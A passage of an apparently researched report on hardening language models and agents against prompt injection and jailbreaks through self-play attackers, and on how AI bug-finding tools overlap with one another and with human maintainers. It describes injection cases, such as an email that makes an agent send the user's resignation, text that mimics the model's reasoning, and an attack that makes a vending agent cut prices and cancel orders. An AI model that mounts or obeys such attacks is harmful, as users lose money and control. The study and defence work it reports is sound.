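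They prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof assumes that harmful answers score below zero and that a refusal scores exactly zero. Suppose some prompt led to a harmful answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's average score below zero. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium.

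Like the guard's 80% policy, this guarantee covers every attacker. The guard can calculate that policy, but nobody knows how to train a language model all the way to an equilibrium. Also, "safe" here means rated safe by the judging model. Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to train both sides, not as a description of the models they produced.

Their measurements show a moderate gain. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74% of the time before the training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. On a set of well-known jailbreaks written by people, self-play did no better than fixed attacks. Three attacks that respond to the defended model's answers also did less well after self-play:

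| Attack on Qwen2.5-14B | Before | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming, over several turns of conversation | 76% | 66% |

Self-play also made the attacks more varied, which had been difficult in adversarial training for Go. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

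### OpenAI's attackers

OpenAI has built the largest attackers of this kind. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that targets Atlas, a browser whose agent can read pages and click on things for the user. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It writes an injection, tests it in a simulator, gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before choosing a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has better information than an outside attacker would.

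This attacker found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether OpenAI's changes had measurably reduced successful injections.

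OpenAI made its attacker model GPT-Red public in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it by self-play against many defending models at once, using about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker earned a reward for a valid attack, and each defender earned one for resisting while still finishing its user's task. When trained against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow type of attack. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one of them often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

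Nasr and colleagues found that people were better attackers than programs, but OpenAI reports the opposite for its program GPT-Red. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), says the program beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 competition, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

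OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red. One type of attack plants text that imitates the model's reasoning, so that the model mistakes the text for its own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red searched again for attacks in the competition's scenarios, its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks saved from that competition.

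GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks chosen to be hard. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left some datasets and all agentic coding out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though some of the recorded failures were scoring errors.

GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and most of the test attacks, and the human prompts had been written for earlier models. The low rates are therefore good evidence of robustness to GPT-Red, including in settings that GPT-5.6 had not trained on, but weaker evidence of robustness to a skilled attacker who uses different methods.

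### How much the moving attacker contributes

A developer's before-and-after rates combine the effect of the attacker with the effects of everything else that changed between two models. To separate these more carefully, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B in several ways. They tested every version with the same attacker, which revises its injections during a task in response to the agent's actions.

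| Training | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attacks, first algorithm | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Fixed attacks, second algorithm | 39.8% | 36.9% |
| In-loop attacker, latest version only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| In-loop attacker, with past versions | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| In-loop attacker, then worked examples | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The in-loop attacker beat fixed attacks from the better of the two algorithms by only five points. Most of the improvement came from the final stage, in which the agent learned from records of two stronger models completing tasks safely while under attack.

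That stage used the in-loop attackers too, to produce the attacks that the stronger models faced. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues gave the same number of worked examples to agents with and without in-loop training:

| Worked examples made under | No in-loop training | After in-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| In-loop attackers | 6.0% | 0.25% |

In-loop attackers helped at both stages. But an agent trained without one, on examples made under fixed attacks, let through 15.0% of attacks, compared with 25.8% for an agent that had only in-loop training. The two figures come from separate test runs. Examples of what to do under attack seem to have helped more than training against a better attacker.

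Zhang and colleagues then froze the finished agent and trained a new attacker against it, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%, far below the rates new adversaries reached against KataGo. However, this attacker started from one of the in-loop attackers and shared the agent's underlying model. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, an untrained agent failed 37.4% of the time, one with only in-loop training 15.8%, and the finished agent 14.1%, so the worked examples added little protection against this less familiar attacker. *CoDeL* (2026) uses a similar moving attacker and reports cutting attack success by 88.5%.

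RETA, a method from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is evidence against the word "only" in Nasr and colleagues' conclusion. He, Wang and colleagues generated the training attacks against a frozen model, so the attacker never saw the defence. They rewarded the attacker for strategies that a running dictionary of its earlier attacks could not explain. They took this idea partly from research on recombined jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They also trained the agent to check, before each action, whether the action follows from what the user asked.

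Six adaptive attacks then succeeded against the defence 2.92% of the time on average with one small model and 3.75% with another, or seven and nine successes in 240 tries (40 test cases per attack). Other defences did far worse on the same kind of test than their results on fixed attacks suggested. With one of the two models, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

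If RETA's result holds up against stronger attackers and on larger models, robustness to adaptive attacks doesn't require an attacker in the training loop. Varied training attacks, and a check that doesn't depend on their wording, may provide much of the same robustness. However, He and colleagues ran all six attacks themselves, and Nasr and colleagues' results give reason for caution about defences that only their designers have tested.

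### Why the attacker may keep an advantage

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* (ICML 2026) suggests that attackers will keep finding gaps. It models a game in which the attacker hides a harmful request by combining skills such as role-play, metaphor and fiction. It finds that the attacker has a built-in advantage because there are often more combinations than a defender can realistically monitor.

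If an attacker knows 20 such skills and can use up to four at once, the defender has to withstand all 6,195 possible combinations, because the attacker needs only one that works. Learning one more skill adds 1,351 combinations.

The paper also derives a provably optimal defence and an attack that is the best reply to a given defence. A practical version of the attack did better than existing methods on several language models. "Optimal" means the best a defender can do within the game. Such a defence may still lose sometimes, as the guard with the best policy still loses 0.8 a night.

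This argument applies most strongly to defenders who have to recognise disguised attacks, and less to defences that ignore an attack's wording. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because a plan fixed in advance would have defeated the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. RETA's check against the user's request is a less strict version of the same idea. Like CaMeL, it relies on the user being trustworthy, so it doesn't help against jailbreaks.

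### The price of an attack

Developers who train against their own attackers mostly don't expect to stop every attack. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to keep making it harder to exploit. Shi and colleagues argue that a combination of defences makes attacks require more resources and pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. By this standard, a defence can be worth having even if a well-funded attacker beats it.

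Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure cost. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and asked whether each defence could be beaten and not how hard it was. But they did record how many attempts the search needed before its first success:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Search success rate | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B trained on attacks) | 73% | 96% | 37 |
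| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 66% | 71% | 110 |

The medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate the difference for the stronger defences. MetaSecAlign's training on known attacks barely lowered the attack success rate, but it more than doubled the number of attempts the attacker needed. PIGuard more than tripled the attempts, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences, since GPT-5 Mini with no defence took more attempts to beat than Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence tested.

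A program can make even 110 attempts at little cost. Whether a higher cost deters an attacker depends on how often they can reuse the result. If an injection costs $10 to find and the attacker emails it to 10,000 people, the search costs a tenth of a cent per target. If a better defence raised the cost to $1,000, the attacker would still spend only ten cents per target, but someone trying to rob one particular person would have to pay the full $1,000. Sending the same text to thousands of people also gives the defender a chance to notice it and block the rest, as Peng and colleagues' rapid-response filters do.

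The attackers in these studies also had unusually good feedback. Nasr and colleagues' automated search received the filter's verdict and confidence score, and the human attackers in their competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. Someone who plants text on a web page usually sees none of this, so real attacks may be harder than the success rates suggest.

An attacker may be able to get the feedback from a simulation of the target, though. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider would have had to build the simulation first, which is easiest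 when the target uses a public model and a published defence.

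## Whether different bug finders find the same bugs

Ordinary software has one advantage over language models. When a programmer adds a missing length check, every attack that relied on its absence stops working, however the attacker found the flaw and whatever they planned to do with it. (Users still have to install the fix.) How well a defence built on one search protects against another therefore depends on overlap. Suppose the defender finds and fixes a set of flaws $D$, and the attacker's search turns up a set $A$. The fixes remove this share of the attacker's flaws:

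$$\frac{|D\cap A|}{|A|}$$

The vertical bars count the flaws in a set, and $D\cap A$ contains the flaws that both sides find. The formula depends only on which flaws each side finds, so a defender with a completely different tool is safe from this attacker if that tool finds everything the attacker finds. Having the attacker's program may not be enough, because it may find different flaws each time it runs.

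The defender never sees the attacker's list, so researchers compare two lists they can see and treat one of them as the attacker's.

### One model, two ways of searching

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two searches for software flaws, both using the model Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, built their own tools and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. In the second, each agent worked alone on an assigned section of code. The collaborating agents found 266 flaws. The agents working alone found 21, including 12 that the first group also found.

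| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's flaws | Removed by the defender's fixes | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | Solitary agents | 21 | 12 (57%) | 9 |
| Solitary agents | Swarm | 266 | 12 (4.5%) | 254 |

How much protection comes from fixing the same 12 flaws depends heavily on who is defending. Even the better-placed defender leaves nine flaws for the attacker, who may need only one.

The swarm and the solitary agents differed in token use as well as organisation. The swarm used 27 million tokens and the solitary agents 6.5 million. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64. If its overlap with the solitary agents' list had also grown at a constant rate, the two would have shared about three flaws by then, and fixing the swarm's flaws would have removed only 14% of those the solitary agents found.

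The solitary agents also searched only each project's core directories, while about half of the swarm's finds were elsewhere. Even within the core, the solitary agents' fixes would have removed only about 9% of the flaws the swarm found. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw there, so much of the swarm's lead came from searching longer and more widely. But the swarm could search the core too, and with four times the budget it still missed nine flaws that the solitary agents found there.

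### How often people found the same flaws

Before AI agents, the best-known measurements of overlap came from two 2017 studies. Both addressed a debate over whether the US government should report the software flaws it discovers to developers or keep them secret for its own use. If other people seldom find the same flaws, secrecy harms the public less.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is a RAND Corporation study of a private collection of more than 200 attacks on zero-day flaws, which are flaws with no public fix. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. An attack lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

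*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records and found a higher figure. Of the 2,679 flaws it examined, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 had reports from at least two different parties, a rediscovery rate of 12.7%.

| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
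| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

Herr and his co-authors criticised RAND's data as small and secret. It covered 207 flaws over 14 years, but only about 127 of them, or about nine a year, had reliable dates, and outsiders could not check the data. The 5.7% figure is also for overlap between a private stockpile and what the public later found. Two rival intelligence agencies might share more flaws than that, because they want the same kinds of access, or fewer, because each has its own specialists.

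The public records also miss many rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out and criminals don't report theirs at all. Two groups found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Other errors inflated the rediscovery rates. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated by itself, and removing such errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

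These rates give the chance that anyone else reports a given flaw before it is fixed, so the overlap between one particular defender and one particular attacker should be even lower. On the 2017 evidence, a company that fixed only the flaws its own staff found would have removed a small share of those a human attacker found.

### AI finds and human fixes

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents find the same bugs as people in 20 software projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They collected the 2,457 bugs that were present in the code on 1 January 2025 and that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. These included bugs of every kind, not only security flaws. Ten models then searched the 1 January versions of the code, a few files at a time.

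The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. It reported 8,285 bugs, of which only 6.7% matched a human fix. A panel of models tried to reproduce samples of the unmatched findings and judged 84% of them real. Human graders largely agreed.

The agents found different kinds of bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of human fixes. Missing cases, where the program fails to handle input it should accept, made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of human fixes. People also fixed more of the bugs that appear only in a particular environment or can be noticed only on a screen. The agents worked mostly by reading code, while maintainers hear from people who run it.

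The agents' findings overlapped much more with each other than with the bugs humans had fixed. On average, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna reported 57% of what another run reported. Paina and colleagues also compared these overlaps within each of 28 types of bug. The share of another run's findings that a Luna run caught was a median of 6.3 times the share of human-fixed bugs it caught, so agents and humans looking for different types of bug doesn't explain the gap.

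Other models also tended to find the same bugs as Luna. Another model found 87% of the human-fixed bugs that all nine Luna runs found and 5% of those that none of the runs found. It would have found 12% to 17% of bugs picked at random from the same types.

These results fit a statistical model in which nearly every run reports the same core of findings and there is an endless supply of rare ones. A defender who runs any capable AI model once removes most of the core. Finding the rare bugs takes many more runs, and two searches will often turn up different ones. For example, five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7% of the human-fixed bugs, while a single run found 15.9% on average.

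A defender with an AI tool would therefore be better prepared for an attacker with a different AI tool than for one who finds bugs the way maintainers do. How far this holds for security is less certain, because maintainers fix bugs that annoy their users, while attackers look for bugs they can exploit. All three programming languages in the study also rule out the memory errors behind many serious attacks.

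### The dispute over isolated code

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described several flaws the model had found in widely used software. One in the operating system FreeBSD let an attacker take over a machine across a network. Another, in OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Two security companies soon tested whether other models could find the same flaws.

Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, tested small or cheap models in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave them only the function containing each flaw and some hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number wraps around. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Only one, which uses just 5.1 billion parameters at a time, fully explained the harder OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that a company's advantage lies in the system around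 the model, which picks out suspicious code and checks the findings, rather than in the model itself.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanner vendor Semgrep, reached a different conclusion. Semgrep gave five models the whole file and asked each one eight times to find the vulnerability. No model fully explained either of the two flaws. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function.

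Fort tested whether models could recognize a flaw, which is easier than discovering one. After a critic raised the problem, he also gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Six models saw it three times each. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one correctly reported none every time. A model that reports a flaw whether or not one exists hasn't detected the flaw. Fort argues that cheap models could make up for their weaknesses by scanning everything, but at that rate of false alarms, someone would have to sort through an enormous number of reports.

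A month later, David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled test at University College London. They chose six flaws that public evidence links to Mythos Preview, including the two above, and gave three models the right file and tools for reading it. Each model tried each flaw three times. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The identifier listed for "Claude Opus 4.7" belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the older model may have produced that weak result.

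The table shows the three tests of the same two flaws. A result counts as a success if the main finding was the right flaw, even if the explanation was incomplete. The exception is the OpenBSD figure in the first row, which includes only full explanations.

| What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One function and hints, eight small or cheap models | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
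| One function, three leading models | 24 of 24 attempts | 16 of 24 attempts |
| Whole file, the same three models | 2 of 24 attempts | 0 of 24 attempts |
| Whole file and reading tools, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 attempts | 0 of 3 attempts |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison, because only the amount of code changed. Most of the difficulty was in finding the right place in the code. Fort had acknowledged that his tests gave only an upper limit on what the models would find in a full scan, and Semgrep's result suggests that the true figure is far lower. But the result also supports his view that the surrounding system matters, since such a system narrows the search.

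Each company also reached a conclusion that favours its products. AISLE sells a system that works with any model. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a language model reads it, and admits that this result is "not unwelcome". In an online discussion, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort called his tests of small models "toy experiments" and pointed to AISLE's record of finding new flaws in real projects. His critic replied that the original article had based its claim about small models on tests that gave the models snippets of code and hints.

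Many failures in David and Gervais's test were plausible reports of a different flaw in the same file. GPT-5.5 found a third Mythos flaw while looking for another one. A few of the other reports may also describe real flaws, but fixing those would not stop an attacker who had the Mythos list.

### Cheap models with the right files

AISLE's staff later ran a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), using 95 publicly recorded flaws that AISLE's system had discovered in eight projects. They gave ten small or inexpensive models between one and seven files to examine, always including the one with the flaw. Each model searched four times, and a larger model judged whether a report matched the known flaw in location, cause, trigger and effect.

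The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95, and five others found at least 50. The language of the code made a large difference:

| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

All six Mythos flaws are also in C, which helps explain why they proved harder. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for a flaw in C is often outside the files the model reads, while the evidence for a flaw in a web application is usually in those files.

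Repeated searches with the same model found different flaws, so running four searches instead of one added between 12 and 20 flaws per model. Using different models helped slightly more. One search by each of the four best models should find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four searches by Luna. Using several models can also cost less. Twelve searches spread over three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while Luna's four searches cost $128.

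These figures are probably too high as estimates of overlap with an unknown attacker. AISLE's AI system had already found all 95 flaws. The flaws were public, so some models may have been trained on descriptions of them. The models were also told which files to read. Everyone who worked on the study was employed by or affiliated with AISLE, which benefits if cheap models do well inside a good system. Simecek and colleagues disclose this interest and have released their data.

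### Duplicate reports

Open-source maintainers see overlap when several people report the same flaw to them. Projects usually put a reported flaw under embargo, which means keeping it secret until they have a fix. This makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime.

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, questioned on a security mailing list whether embargoes, which keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, still made sense for flaws found with language models. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could find what a researcher had found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Lang, of the software company Red Hat, replied that his team was receiving reports of the same flaw from independent groups during the embargo.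 Greg KH, a senior Linux maintainer, reported duplicates arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another contributor warned that the next person to run the tool might not send a duplicate report but instead attack the project while it was still keeping the flaw secret.

The most useful estimate is Bagnall's, that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. That is more than twice the 2017 figure of 12.7%. But it is an impression from one project, and Android's rate was already 21.9% before such tools existed. More people also send reports now, which would raise the duplicate rate even if their tools were no more alike than before.

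ROI AI, a vendor of AI security analysis, was sceptical. It had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of flaws drew duplicates and OpenStack always mentioned them, the chance of no duplicates in 12 reports would be less than 1%. At the 2017 rate, it would be about 20%. So duplication probably varies a good deal between projects, unless OpenStack's maintainers hadn't told the company about duplicates. ROI AI also argued that duplicates are useful because they show which flaws to fix first.

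In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds agreed with the maintainers, complaining in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* of "enormous duplication" because so many people were running the same tools and getting the same results. The kernel's new documentation adds that several researchers often find the same AI-detected bug on the same day. Under the revised rules, developers should generally treat flaws found with AI as already public, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026).

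Bagnall pointed out that language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so projects that share code still have reason to keep bugs secret until they can release their fixes together.

We would expect reports to arrive on the same day if most people's tools find the same set of easy flaws. A maintainer who runs those tools before a release can fix these flaws without knowing who else will use the tools. But the mailing lists provide no evidence about flaws that only one person has found or that attackers have kept to themselves.

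### What a close analogue has to share

A defender's tool can resemble the attacker's in its model, its scaffold (the software that divides up the work and checks the results), its budget and the code it searches.

A defender who had the attacker's model but not the attacker's scaffold would miss most of the bugs the attacker found. GPT-5.6 Luna found 0.9% of the human-fixed bugs when Paina and colleagues asked it to audit each project in a single session, and 7.6% when a scaffold gave it a few files at a time.

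A larger budget can partly replace a better model. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of the human-fixed bugs it found from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the cost from $8 to $131. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol found 16.9% at medium effort for $678.

This substitution has limits. Anthropic also ran a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, which found 41 flaws. Even if the Mythos swarm had also found all 41, fixing them would have removed only 15% of the 266 flaws on the Mythos list. For difficult flaws, such as the one in OpenBSD, a weaker model may be a poor substitute for a stronger one, however good its scaffold is.

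The code searched may matter most, and it's the easiest of the four for a defender to get right. Semgrep's leading models succeeded on the FreeBSD flaw in 2 of 24 attempts, and in 24 of 24 when they had only one function to read. Defenders don't have to guess which directories an attacker will choose if they have the resources to search them all. They also know their own code, so they can direct a model to the parts that handle untrusted input.

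A defender whose bug finder closely resembles the attacker's still misses some of the flaws the attacker would find. Suppose an attacker would find ten flaws, and the defender has an 87% chance of having fixed each one, the highest rate in any of these comparisons between models. If the chances are independent, the defender has a 25% chance of having fixed all ten. At the 57% rate from Anthropic's experiment, that chance falls to 0.4%.

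Programmers can remove some flaws without finding them. In the HoF-Bench collection, memory errors are concentrated in C, where the models did worst. Rewriting C code in a memory-safe language prevents most of these errors, including some that neither attackers' nor defenders' tools would have found.

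## Programmes that give defenders the attacking model first

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release. It gave the model to selected defenders instead, about 50 organisations by late May. Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for letting defenders use a dangerous capability before attackers do.

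The policy applies the middle form of the claim, because it gives defenders a close analogue of the tools that attackers will probably have later. It works only if attackers' models find many of the same flaws and defenders fix those flaws before such models spread. The comparisons between bug finders only partly support the first condition.

### The argument for teaching AI agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues had made the most forceful case for such a policy two months earlier. They assume an attacker who wants money, has good technical skills and can run the best AI agents, but is short of human labour. The agents don't need to be expert hackers, because if each attempt costs $100 and a victim pays $20,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 200 attempts. Small or badly maintained systems that human hackers used to ignore become worth attacking.

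Besides the problem of open-weight models, they give three other reasons why developers can't prevent this by making models safer. Removing examples of attacks from the training data leaves a model's general ability to reason about code intact. Filters examine single prompts and answers, so they can miss an attack made up of steps that each look harmless. Restricting access works only until someone leaks, copies or openly releases a comparable model.

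They consider such attacks inevitable, so they want defenders to have agents that can carry out whole attacks. An ordinary scanner may list a hundred flaws, whereas an agent that breaks into a copy of the system shows which ones an attacker could use. When they wrote, the best agents were still poor at much of this work. The top score they listed was 28.9% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must write an input that triggers a flaw in a large software project. By October, language models could find more than 85% of the benchmark's flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

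The argument supports the prediction of more attacks better than it supports the remedy. If an agent breaks into a small company through a password nobody changed, the company could have prevented the attack by changing it.

### Who got access

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April and explained its reasoning in a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It expected several companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Its partners would use Mythos Preview to search their own products for flaws, while Anthropic searched open-source projects and reported what it found to the maintainers.

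Through a separate Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic lifted some restrictions on its other models for security professionals who applied. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* reports that by October the company had merged the two programmes into three tiers of access. Anthropic also began offering open-source projects free periodic scans by its strongest models.

OpenAI's trusted-access programme similarly relaxes restrictions for defenders who verify their identity. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), OpenAI also unveiled a bug-finding programme called Daybreak in May, the same month Microsoft unveiled MDASH. Glasswing is the easiest of these to assess because Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to its open-source findings.

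### From findings to fixes

After a month, Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox result is the closest Glasswing has to a comparison of a stronger and a weaker model on the same product, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

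Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but judged only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

Far fewer flaws got fixed. The table compares figures from Anthropic's dashboard in May, as quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), and in November, as reported in *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

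| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 counts all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

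Even by the higher count, about seven reported flaws remain unpatched for every one patched. Some of those reports describe trivial problems or none at all. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, spent hours checking five findings that Mythos Preview had labelled "confirmed" and found one flaw, of low severity. VulnCheck says that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six, all of low severity. By November, outside firms had reviewed about 17% of all findings and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

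The rest of the gap comes from a shortage of people. Anthropic had more findings than its reviewers could check. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Companies fixing their own code patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for Anthropic's business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times the number of patches maintainers had released by then for Anthropic's reports. The tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already publicly available. Anthropic didn't break down the 2,100 flaws by severity, so they may have been less serious. Still, having staff who could act on a weaker model's findings seems to have mattered more at that stage than having the strongest model.

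Delay gives other people time to find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in November, up from two in September, and thinks other people are finding flaws that are still in Anthropic's queue. But some of the duplicates may be flaws that Claude reported twice. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 2027 it would give maintainers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for others, down from 90. Mirko Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) gives rediscovery as the reason. A shorter deadline may push maintainers to act sooner, but if they can't, attackers will learn about a flaw that has no fix.

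### How often attackers used the flaws

Fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if someone would have exploited it. For VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity checked 1,061 published flaws credited to AI tools against the company's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Of these, 14 (1.3%) were on the list. Glasswing accounted for 126 published flaws, and attackers had exploited one. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited 442 flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two.

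Garrity concludes that flaws found by AI are no more likely to be attacked than others, because the overall rate for the half-year was also about 1.4%. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the overall rate is the number of flaws first added to VulnCheck's list in those six months (495) divided by the number published in the same period. About 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year, whereas the flaws credited to AI are presumably mostly recent. Judging by the ages VulnCheck gives, attackers exploited somewhere between 0.5% and 1% of the flaws published in the half-year before the period ended. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could easily be as low as 0.7% or as high as 2.2%. AI-found flaws may therefore be more likely to be attacked than other new flaws, or about as likely.

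Either way, attackers used very few of the flaws, perhaps because defenders fixed them in time. This is plausible for Firefox, where Mozilla fixed all 271 itself, but less so for open-source projects, most of whose reported flaws still had no patch in November. Attacks on those flaws may also have gone unnoticed, since VulnCheck's comparison covers only published flaws.

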